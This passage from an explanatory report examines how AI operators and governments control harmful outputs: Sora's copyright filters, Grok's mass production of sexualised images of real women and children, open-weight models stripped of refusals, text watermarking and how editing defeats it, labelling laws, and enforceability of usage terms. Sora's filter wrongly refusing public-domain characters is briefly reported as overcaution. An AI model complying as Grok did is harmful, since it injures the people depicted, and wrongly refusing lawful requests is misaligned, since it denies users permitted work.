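Users were soon making videos of SpongeBob cooking illegal drugs. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, said that infringing videos had "proliferated" and that OpenAI, not the studios, was responsible for preventing them, according to TheWrap's *MPA Calls on OpenAI to Take ‘Immediate and Decisive Action’*. Mark Lemley, who defends training on copyrighted works, said that OpenAI was exposing itself to many lawsuits over the cartoon characters (CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025)). Three days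 after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners control "similar to the opt-in model for likeness" in *Sora update #1*, but warned that some unwanted videos would still get through.

The opt-in policy for people was not working either. The actor Bryan Cranston told his union, SAG-AFTRA, that users had generated videos of him without his permission, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. The talent agencies also complained, and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. objected to "disrespectful depictions" of him. By October 20, OpenAI had agreed to take down the King videos, promised performers a say over whether and how users could simulate them, and joined the union in backing a federal law on digital replicas (MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025)).

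The new filter blocked some legitimate requests and let some forbidden ones through. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that it refused to show Dracula in Paris because of "similarity to third-party content" and also blocked Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, though all three characters are in the public domain. 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* found that users could easily get around the filter to generate Nintendo characters and real people. These were journalists' spot checks, so they don't show how often the filter failed.

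Changing from opt-out to opt-in means the operator has to get permission before owners object, but it makes filtering harder. The filter has to recognise every protected character that nobody has licensed, rather than only those whose owners have objected. Faces are more manageable, because an app can let users insert only people who have recorded themselves and given permission. It still has to stop users from describing a celebrity in words, which is presumably how some of the unauthorised videos were made. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, less than six months after the launch, so there was little time to improve the filter.

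### Lyrics in Claude

The music publishers suing Anthropic had a request that was easier to meet, since they could provide a list of songs. The January 2025 agreement kept Anthropic's lyrics filters in place and also covers its new models. If the publishers find lyrics getting through, they can notify Anthropic, which has to investigate and explain what it will do. The agreement did not require Anthropic to admit that it had acted unlawfully.

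This arrangement solves part of the detection problem described earlier, because the people harmed can test the product themselves and the operator must respond. Few people will work hard to get lyrics out of Claude when a search engine supplies them in seconds, so the filter mostly has to stop ordinary requests. Anthropic's protections for text have been weaker against determined attackers, as the recovery of *Harry Potter* from Claude showed.

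### Grok and the undressed photographs

At the end of December 2025, many people on the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of women so they appeared in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly under the original picture.

Working from a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The *New York Times*, also using a sample, estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center's definition included people in swimwear, and it did not establish how many of the people shown had agreed. Even so, a small fraction of either total would mean a very large number of victims.

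xAI at first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on January 12, 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act. Two days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16, and the European Commission opened its own investigation of X later that month. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access after the company promised safeguards.

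The restrictions were incomplete. In tests that Reuters published in early February, reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. It produced sexualised images in response to 45 of the first 55 prompts. Competing chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or very similar requests, so the limits of filters at the time do little to explain Grok's failure.

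### When blocking worked

A government or court could reach the operator in all of these cases. The cases differ in how clearly the operator could define the forbidden material and in what it stood to lose.

| Case | How clear the category was | What failure could cost the operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons questions to Claude | Clear for most chemistry and biology | A disaster, or losing the right to sell the model | Rare bypasses, some wrong refusals |
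| Lyrics in Claude | Clear, since the publishers supplied the songs | A court order and damages | A continuing duty to filter and to answer complaints |
| Characters in Sora 2 | Unclear | Lawsuits from the largest studios | Lawful characters blocked, protected ones still generated |
| Undressing in Grok | Clear | Little, until governments acted | Mass abuse, then partial limits |

Grok is the most informative case because the technology and the category of forbidden output stayed the same while the pressure on the company changed. The company revised its rules within days of losing access to two countries. The Sora dispute shows that pressure alone is not enough. OpenAI faced opponents with plenty of money and lawyers but still could not write a filter to identify which characters were protected.

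Pressure also seems to favour people who are already powerful. Cranston had a union and King had an estate. A woman whose neighbour used Grok to undress her in a photo had neither, and had to rely on regulators to notice that the same had happened to many others.

### Why the controls stay on the server

Most of these layers run on the operator's computers, so they are not included when someone downloads a model. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and a little fine-tuning removes them. Stability AI supplied a filter for sexual images with the first version of Stable Diffusion, but people running the model at home could disable the filter by editing the code.

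The June order would not have worked against such a model. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and write the same demonstration. Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed Kimi, is known for open-weight models, which no government can recall.

Evidence about what people make with open-weight models is partial because nobody logs the requests. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons for image models, each built to imitate an identifiable person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of the add-ons depicted women, and many had descriptions that suggested a sexual purpose. Someone with a good home computer could make one in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs. The download counts don't show how many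 images people generated or whether they shared them.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child abuse images, examined a single dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in one month of 2023. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 illegal under British law. The offenders mainly used open-weight image generators, which they could run at home without any company seeing the requests.

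A hosted service can also produce this material, as Grok did, but its operator can change the service for everyone at once. For an open-weight model, the useful safety test measures what the model can do with its refusals removed, and the developer has to run that test before release. OpenAI ran a test of this kind when it attacked its own gpt-oss.

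## Can outputs be recognised and removed after they spread?

An operator's filters have no effect once a user saves a picture or a song and posts it somewhere else, and people who run an open-weight model at home may have no filters at all. Someone then has to recognise the output wherever it appears, find out who made it, and get it taken down.

### Signed metadata and watermarks

An image file can include text, called metadata, that names the program that made the picture, but anyone can edit this text. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard that makes such edits detectable. An image generator that follows the standard writes a statement naming itself, calculates a short code from the picture's data, and signs both with a key that only the company that runs it holds. A newspaper that receives the file can check the signature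 with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the picture or the statement.

A valid signature is good evidence of where a file came from, but a missing one proves very little. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) explain in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that metadata is easy to remove and that social networks often strip it from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy. Most real photographs have no signature either, so a missing signature doesn't distinguish a generated picture from a real one.

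A watermark is a slight change to the pixels, sounds or word choices of the content itself, in a pattern that a detector can find but a person doesn't notice. It can therefore survive when a file's metadata is lost. Companies can use both, and a watermark can help software recover lost metadata. But each detector looks only for particular marks. At the time of Rijsbosch and colleagues' study, Meta said that it watermarked its images but had not released a detector, so outsiders could not check. According to Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Google has since worked with Apple, Nvidia, OpenAI and others to make such tools work across companies.

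### A secret preference for certain words

Text is harder to mark than a picture, because a paragraph has perhaps a hundred words to adjust instead of millions of pixels, and readers notice a clumsy word. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed a way to do it. Before the model picks each token, the software combines a secret key with the previous token to select part of the vocabulary, say a quarter of it, and makes those tokens a little more likely. Readers see nothing odd, because a sentence can usually continue in several good ways. Someone who has the key can check for the mark by working out which quarter the software favoured at each step and counting how often the text used it.

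Suppose a text has 200 tokens. In ordinary writing, about 50 of them would come from the favoured quarter by chance, but the detector counts 100. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) gives the standard score, where *G* is the count, *T* is the length and *γ* is the share expected by chance:

*z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))* = (100 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 8.2

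The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured tokens, and the bottom is the usual size of chance variation, about six tokens here. An ordinary text would reach 100 less than once in a trillion tries. A common threshold for calling a text watermarked is a ratio of 4.

The score depends heavily on length. A 20-token message with ten favoured tokens has the same proportion but scores only 2.6, and about one ordinary message in 70 would score at least as high. Altering a text also weakens the mark. If only 60 of the 200 tokens are still favoured after the changes, the score falls to 1.6 and the detector no longer flags the text.

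### Google's trial on Gemini

Google's SynthID-Text is the best-known text watermark in commercial use. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes how it chooses each token, a word or part of a word, by a knockout tournament. In a small example, the software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, sometimes with repeats, and pairs them off. A function that depends on a secret key and the previous four tokens gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. The higher score wins each match, with ties broken at random. The second and third rounds use new functions, and the last candidate left becomes the next token. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds.

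To check a text, the detector averages these secret scores over all the words in the text. The average should be about one half in unmarked text, and it is higher in marked text. With two contestants in every match, the tournament doesn't change a word's chance of being picked, averaged over the random seeds, so Google expected the marking not to reduce the quality of the text.

Google tested its text watermark on real users by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across nearly 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, neither of them statistically significant. In a separate comparison of responses to 3,000 questions, raters had no significant preference for either version. Google now uses this watermark on Gemini's text. The live trial did not measure how often a detector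 finds the watermark in text that people have copied, cut and reposted. The team measured detection separately, on smaller models.

The *Nature* paper describes several limits of watermarking. When a model is nearly certain of the next word, as when it names a capital city, the tournament has almost no alternatives to choose from. Larger models tend to be more certain, so watermarking may get harder as models improve. It also requires other companies to cooperate and is hard to enforce on open-weight models. Editing the text weakens the watermark.

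### How much of the mark survives

Later studies have measured that last weakness. *Watermark under Fire* (2024) compared ten text watermarks under many kinds of alteration. *SAMark* (2026) proposed a rival to SynthID-Text and compared the two, so there was an incentive to look for weaknesses in SynthID-Text. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), Tamim and Khan asked whether a detector's result would stand up in an American court. They tested three watermarks on 30 texts each, using an open-source version of SynthID-Text rather than Google's own detector.

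| Test of SynthID-Text | Detected when intact | Detected after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| *Watermark under Fire*, as Tamim and Khan report it | 99.8% | 49.8% |
| *SAMark* | 99% to 100% | roughly 23% to 59% |
| Tamim and Khan | 6 of 30 texts | 1 of 59 altered versions |

Tamim and Khan's detector returned "uncertain" for 80% of the marked texts, so their low figure for intact text doesn't mean the watermark was absent. They tested few texts with one set of settings, which makes the result more a warning about careless use than a measurement of Google's system. The drop in detection after alteration is better established, because several groups have found it. *VOW* (2026) reports that none of the schemes it tested stayed reliably detectable after rewriting.

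Detectors also flag some unmarked texts by mistake. *SAMark* reports its figures at a threshold where the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 100 students. Software that relies on writing style instead of a watermark can be worse. Dathathri and colleagues note that it is inconsistent and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often.

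A clear positive result on a long, unaltered text is strong evidence that AI generated it, but a negative result is almost no evidence that a person wrote it. Text watermarks are therefore more useful for sorting large amounts of unedited text than for catching someone who wants to hide a text's origin. AI developers can also use them to filter generated material out of their training data, since models can get worse when they train on it.

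### Four mandates

Google wants Congress to require watermarks and C2PA metadata, but several governments have already passed rules of their own.

| Rule | Who must mark | What platforms must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative systems | Nothing specific under this article | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| California's SB 942 | Generators with over a million monthly users | Large platforms must show origin data from 2027 | August 2, 2026, after a delay from January |
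| China's labelling measures | Services that generate content | Check files for marks and warn viewers | September 1, 2025 |
| India's amended IT rules | Services that generate or alter content | Large platforms must ask uploaders and check their answers | February 20, 2026 |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires marks that software can read and that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". A provider could cite the results for altered text to argue that more reliable marks aren't feasible. A company that uses an AI system to publish a deepfake must also tell viewers that the content is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

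The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on June 10, 2026, sets out how to comply. The code is voluntary, but the Commission says it will focus enforcement on whether signatories follow it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the final version dropped some requirements from the first draft and added technical detail. By November 18, the code had 266 signatories, 103 of whom had signed the section on marking (European Commission, 2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Because the grace period for existing systems ended only on December 2, the rule has almost no enforcement record for the generators that most people use.

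The duty to mark outputs falls on whoever provides a finished system, such as an app or a website, even if the system is free and open-source. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that these provisions place no duty on model developers or ordinary users. A hobbyist who runs a model at home to imitate our singer doesn't have to mark anything.

California's SB 942 requires the companies it covers to give AI outputs a hidden mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as this is feasible, and to offer a free detector. The law covers pictures, video and audio but not text, so it would not help a reader who wants to know whether a novel was machine-written. Europe's marking duty does cover text, but a visible label is required only for text on matters of public interest, so a novel would not need one.

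**China and India** put more of the work on platforms. In China, a platform must label a post as AI-generated if it finds a generator's metadata, as "possibly" AI-generated if it finds no metadata but the uploader says AI made the content, and as "suspected" if the platform itself detects signs of AI. A service may give a user an unlabelled copy if the user accepts responsibility, but it must keep a record for at least six months. India requires a visible label and, where feasible, permanent metadata that identifies the service. It also cut the time platforms have to act on an official removal order from 36 hours to three, which leaves little time to check whether an order is justified.

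### What generators and platforms did

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 popular image generators before Europe's duty to mark AI output began. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or of a flood if the system refused to show Trump. They then checked the files for metadata and for the two invisible watermarks that had public detectors. Nineteen systems (38%) marked at least some of their pictures. Only four always put a visible label on the picture, and another five added one that users could avoid, for instance by paying.

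Companies that built their own models did best, with eight of ten marking their pictures in some form. Marks were often missing further along the supply chain. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs offered watermarking software with their models, but the researchers found no watermark in pictures from many of the apps built on those models. The true share using watermarks could be somewhat higher than 38%, because some watermarks have no public detector.

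A mark helps viewers only if a platform reads it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with Sora, which carried C2PA metadata, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, in a notice in the description. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of its 516 AI-generated test posts. Several of these platforms belong to companies that had promised to label such content, and some to companies that make the generators.

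Political advertisers often don't disclose that they used AI. Fortune reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI in the 2026 US midterm campaigns by October 11, and that more than 70% did not disclose it. Some of these videos used AI only in place of stock footage, so the figure doesn't show how many voters were deceived. It does suggest that a rule relying on people to disclose AI use in what they publish will miss much of this content unless somebody checks.

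### Forty-eight hours to remove an intimate image

The main American law on removal is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The act made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are "authentic or synthetic". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the criminal ban took effect immediately.

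Platforms had another year to prepare, and since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to let people report such images. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that a platform must remove a reported image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request or face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

Suppose a man uses an AI tool to undress his neighbour in a photograph and posts the result. She can have the picture removed without knowing which tool he used or proving that AI was involved, so she avoids the detection problems that make watermarks unreliable. But she has to find the picture first and report it separately to every site where it appears, and people can save it during the 48 hours each site has to remove it. StopNCII, a British-run service, reduces the work of reporting by calculating a digital fingerprint of an image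 on the victim's own device. Participating platforms compare uploads with the fingerprint, so she doesn't have to send them the picture.

The Act also gives platforms a reason to remove too much. A company that leaves up a reported image risks a fine, but one that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected, and the Act gives the person who posted it no procedure for contesting the removal. Digital-rights groups worry that people will use false reports to silence critics. Requiring platforms to restore images after a counter-notice would help people whose lawful posts were removed, but it would also put some victims' images back online while the dispute continued.

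Enforcement has been cautious so far. The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website on the day the duty began, and that month it sent warning letters to 12 companies offering tools that undress people in photographs. It objected that the companies had no process for victims to request removal, but wrote that its letter "does not reflect a formal determination" that the company broke the law. There is no public sign that the FTC has sued or fined anyone under the Act's platform rules, so victims can't tell how much pressure those rules put on a site that ignores them.

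### A right to one's own voice

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images, so it doesn't cover a cloned voice. The singer's rights depend on where she lives. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's names, faces and voices, expressly including simulations. She could sue whoever published the fake song, and also anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without permission. If she has an exclusive contract with a record label, the label can bring the claim for her.

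An add-on built from her albums to imitate her would probably fail the "main purpose" test. The maker of a general music generator such as Suno could argue that imitating her is a small part of what its tool does, even if the tool can do so convincingly. Older laws can also apply to voice cloning. In New York, two voice actors' claims against the company Lovo survived its motion to dismiss in 2025.

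The NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the United States a right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and would require platforms to remove unauthorised replicas when notified. Its sponsors reintroduced it in Congress in April 2025, but it has not become law. Without it, a singer in a state with weak protection has to rely on a platform's own rules.

Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025 as an amendment to copyright law, planned for March 31, 2026. It would let anyone demand the removal of a realistic generated imitation of their face, voice or body shared without their consent. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire. The proposal would cover both a singer and a schoolgirl whose classmates have faked a video of her, whereas American publicity laws mostly developed around commercial exploitation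 and suit the singer better.

None of these rights requires the victim to show that her recordings or photographs were in the training data. That is a considerable advantage, since a model can clone a voice that wasn't in its training data.

### Banning the tools

Some lawmakers want to stop undressing tools from producing fake nude images at all. In 2024, before any special ban existed, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving Californians. This shows that governments can act against commercial operators, though new sites are cheap to set up.

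Minnesota went further after people used Grok to digitally undress large numbers of women in photographs. Its law makes website operators, software developers and others liable if they let users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part not visible in the original. Legislators passed it in May 2026 by 197 votes to one (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. The company told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because of the law (MPR News, 2026).

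A federal judge refused to suspend the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited so long to sue. On October 2 an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Neither order settles whether the ban is constitutional.

xAI argues that the law restricts free speech. Fortune (2026) reported its complaint that the definition of an intimate part includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for Grok but agrees that Minnesota's law is far too broad. The objection has some force, because the law applies when an operator merely allows such an image, so it could reach a general photo editor as well as an undressing app. A ban limited to tools designed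 or advertised for undressing people would be easier to defend in court, but it might miss Grok, which is a general chatbot.

Other output rules have had mixed results in court. California's law on election deepfakes was struck down on free-speech grounds, while Minnesota's survived a free-speech challenge in 2025. Laws against harmful speech are easier to defend when they punish a specific publication that injured someone than when they restrict a tool in advance.

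The EU has also chosen to ban undressing apps. The ban takes effect in December 2026 as part of a package amending the AI Act, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance consultancy. Such a ban can remove an app from European stores and websites, but it can't recall the tens of thousands of downloadable add-ons that imitate particular people.

### Harms that a label doesn't change

Marking an output as AI-generated helps prevent deception. A viewer who learns that a politician's speech is generated can disregard it, and a listener can decide not to pay for an imitation. Some harms, however, don't depend on anyone being deceived about an output's origin.

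Suppose a chatbot reveals a woman's home address to a man who has been stalking her. Even if the answer carries a perfect watermark, he still knows where she lives. A label saying that AI produced the text might make him doubt the address, but he can check it by going there. Likewise, a watermark or label on the asthma caption under the birthday photograph would not stop other people from learning about the girl's health, which is what harms her.

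Watermarking also doesn't make instructions for building a weapon less dangerous. The person who asked for them already knows they came from a model. He has no reason to publish them where a detector could read them, and his handwritten notes wouldn't carry the watermark. After an attack, a watermark might help investigators connect a document to a service, which could assist a prosecution but wouldn't undo the harm.

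Labelling a fake nude as AI-generated helps the woman in it only a little. An employer may learn from the label that the picture isn't real, but she still knows that her colleagues have seen it. A label also does little for the owner of a copied song or photograph, because the owner's claim depends on the resemblance, whatever tool produced the copy.

### Recognising, tracing and removing

The three steps don't succeed or fail together, and the table gives a judgement on each for some typical outputs.

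| Output | Can someone recognise it? | Can someone trace the maker? | Is there a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nude on a social network | Yes, once the victim learns of it | Sometimes, through the account that posted it | Removal in 48 hours in the US, but not of saved copies |
| Singer's cloned voice on a streaming service | Usually, by ear or from a mark | Sometimes, through the uploader's account | Depends on the state or the platform's rules |
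| Generated mystery novel | Unreliably | Usually, through the publisher's account | None, unless it copies protected text |
| Home address in a chatbot's answer | Only by the user or the operator | Yes, if the operator keeps logs | A filter for next time |
| Weapon instructions from a model at home | No | No | None before an attack |

AI outputs are easiest to recognise when people can see or hear who is being imitated. They are hardest to recognise when they are text or stay on one person's computer. Embedded marks help most with pictures and recordings that seem ordinary and reach many strangers, but platforms have often failed to show viewers the marks already in these files.

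A watermark normally identifies the tool that made an output, and finding the user then requires the operator's records. xAI has traced users this way, and has begun suing people who it says got round Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of others. Open-weight models have no such records to search. Even the link to the tool can be uncertain. Tamim and Khan point out that a positive result might come from a forged mark, or from a second model that learned the pattern by training on the first one's text. They concluded that none of the three watermarks they tested met more than two of the five factors that American federal judges use to assess scientific evidence.

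Removal is the most promising of the three, partly because it doesn't depend on the other two. A platform can delete a reported picture without knowing who made it or how. But copies may remain on other sites, in private chats and on people's phones, and many kinds of imitation are not yet covered by any removal law.

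## Do usage terms and model licences hold?

An AI company's terms may forbid a harmful output that no law covers. Most companies attach terms to their models, and some lawmakers rely on those terms to prevent misuse. To enforce its terms, a company needs either a legal right that a court will recognise or a practical way to end the user's access.

### What the clauses forbid

An acceptable-use policy lists what customers may not do with a hosted model. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google overlap heavily. They forbid illegal activity, impersonation and invasions of privacy, and restrict professional advice that no qualified person has checked. Some rules go further than the law, such as OpenAI's ban on using its models for political campaigning.

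Open-weight licences apply similar rules to models that people download. Meta's Llama licence comes with an acceptable-use policy and, since version 3.1, has required anyone who builds a new model on Llama to start the new model's name with "Llama". "Responsible AI" licences, such as the OpenRAIL family, let people copy and alter a model but prohibit a list of uses. Stable Diffusion's licence, for example, prohibits using the model to give medical advice.

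Other clauses protect the company from competitors. OpenAI's March 2023 terms barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have had similar rules. Llama 2's licence prohibited using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model, but Meta dropped that restriction in Llama 3.1.

### Whether the company owns anything to license

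Copyright gives an ordinary software licence much of its force. If a developer permits only non-commercial copying of its program, a rival that sells copies infringes its copyright. HarperCollins's training licence has the same backing, because copyright protects the books. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that AI companies have no comparable right in what their users receive. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley is a law professor who co-wrote *Fair Learning*, which defended training on public data.

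The U.S. Copyright Office registers only works with a human author, and it compares a prompt to the instructions a client gives an artist. When a user asks for a poem about copyright in Shakespeare's style, the model generates the rhymes and the words. If anyone owns part of the result, it is probably the user. AI companies hardly dispute this, since their terms usually give users whatever rights the company has in an output.

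Whether copyright protects a model's parameters is a closer question. Copyright protects the 1s and 0s of an ordinary program because a person wrote the code that a compiler translated into them. A model's parameters are billions of numbers set automatically in training rather than written by a person, and they work more like a procedure, which copyright does not cover, than like expression. Henderson and Lemley predict that courts would therefore deny parameters copyright protection.

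A company could argue instead that the parameters are a compilation of its training data. But it rarely owns that data, and it would be agreeing with the authors suing it that its model contains copies of their work. Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but users can switch to another program that does the same job.

### What a contract can reach

A contract can bind people who agreed to it, even without copyright. American courts usually enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but are much less likely to enforce terms that a website only links to. People often re-upload open-weight models with the licence changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found that a public Stable Diffusion page run by Stability AI itself linked to no terms.

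A valid contract may still be unenforceable because federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about how far this preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced a contractual ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. Many courts follow that decision.

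In 2022 the Second Circuit in New York refused to enforce the website Genius's terms against Google, which had copied its transcriptions of song lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court rejected its claim because it sought control over copying, which copyright law governs. A company that sued over the copying of its chatbot's answers would be in nearly the same position. Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, went further in 2024. He dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, which had scraped and sold public posts, and wrote that X would "entrench its own private copyright system".

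Terms that ban training rival models are the most likely to fail, because the licensor's only complaint is copying and the purpose is to limit competition. A ban on impersonation is more likely to hold, since it concerns deception.

Usage terms, like performers' agreements, also bind only the people who agreed to them. If a user asks a chatbot 10,000 questions and posts the answers online, a start-up can train on them without ever accepting the chatbot's terms. *License to Distill*, by the venture-capital firm Variant, describes ways to arrange this deliberately. A middleman can resell access to a model and keep the conversations, or users can sell their own conversations through a browser extension. Developers of open-weight models publish the files for people to share, so copies can reach people who never agreed to the licence.

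Anti-hacking law is unlikely to help enforce usage terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with lawful access to a computer system does not break that law merely by misusing what they find there.

### The best reply

Henderson and Lemley accept that businesses may obey usage terms that may be unenforceable to avoid a long lawsuit, and that courts following *ProCD* might enforce some of them. According to *Contractual Override* (2025), no US statute clearly stops contracts from overriding copyright's exceptions. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) argues that contracts already give AI vendors something close to property in what their systems learn, but urges courts to hesitate before enforcing such terms where copyright law has deliberately left that learning unprotected.

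The argument that terms deter misuse is persuasive when applied to companies with lawyers and a reputation to lose, but it has little bearing on an anonymous man who makes fake nudes at home. Terms can also deter good-faith researchers. Llama 3.2's policy forbade users to get around its safety measures and made no exception for researchers testing them. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

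AI companies have their own reason to avoid a test case, because they train on websites whose terms often forbid it. A ruling that upheld OpenAI's ban on copying outputs would also help websites enforce their own terms, which restricted crawling for 45% of the text in C4.

### What operators do about violations

Henderson and Lemley knew of no model maker that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms at the time they wrote. After Llama leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to websites hosting copies, then gave up as the copies multiplied and people contested the notices. Stable Diffusion's licences forbade harassment, but the suit against websites that had adapted open models to make fake nude images of people came from San Francisco's city attorney. xAI's recent suits against Grok users may test such terms if the claims rely on them.

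Closing an account is much easier than suing, because the company does not need to prove damage or persuade a judge. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the developer of a political committee's chatbot, which imitated presidential candidate Dean Phillips to talk to voters. OpenAI has also published reports on covert influence campaigns that it found on its services, including an Iranian one, but these cover only the campaigns it caught.

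Account bans depend on the operator recognising misuse, but a fraudulent email can look exactly like an honest one. Companies also do not enforce some clauses. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice even though the terms restricted such advice.

### When outputs become training data

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers built a small model, Alpaca, by training one of Meta's Llama models on answers from an OpenAI model. Developers commonly use the method to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is also the easiest way to learn from a competitor's hosted model.

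In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to prompt Claude over 16 million times (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). That averages fewer than 700 prompts per account, so a typical account might not have stood out. In June Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had extracted 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

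By September Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories of distilling Claude, and it estimated that one Alibaba operation involved 151 million exchanges. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists the methods, which included using stolen credit cards and buying transcripts from resellers. The September figure may include activity Anthropic had not found in June, so it does not prove that copying continued after the company intervened.

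These accusations come from one company. Chen and Zhang, writing in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted a Chinese industry researcher who called distillation common practice and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". He is right that distillation is common, but that does not excuse fake accounts or stolen cards. American developers are poorly placed to object to the copying itself, since they defend their own training on other people's work as fair use.

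The US government has since taken up the complaint. It threatened sanctions in July, and Beijing replied by accusing American companies of training their models on Chinese data, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). On September 8, American agencies published an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much China's AI industry depends on the practice.

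The clause seems to have achieved little. It gave Anthropic a clear ground for closing accounts, but the company could have closed fraudulent accounts without it. More pressure came from threatened sanctions, which do not depend on a contract. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) describes how ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models that year and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic did not accuse ByteDance, but the ban was ByteDance's own rule.

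### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most serious dispute over usage terms, between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, began before anyone had accused the department of breaking them. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It loosened its usual terms for national-security work but still barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

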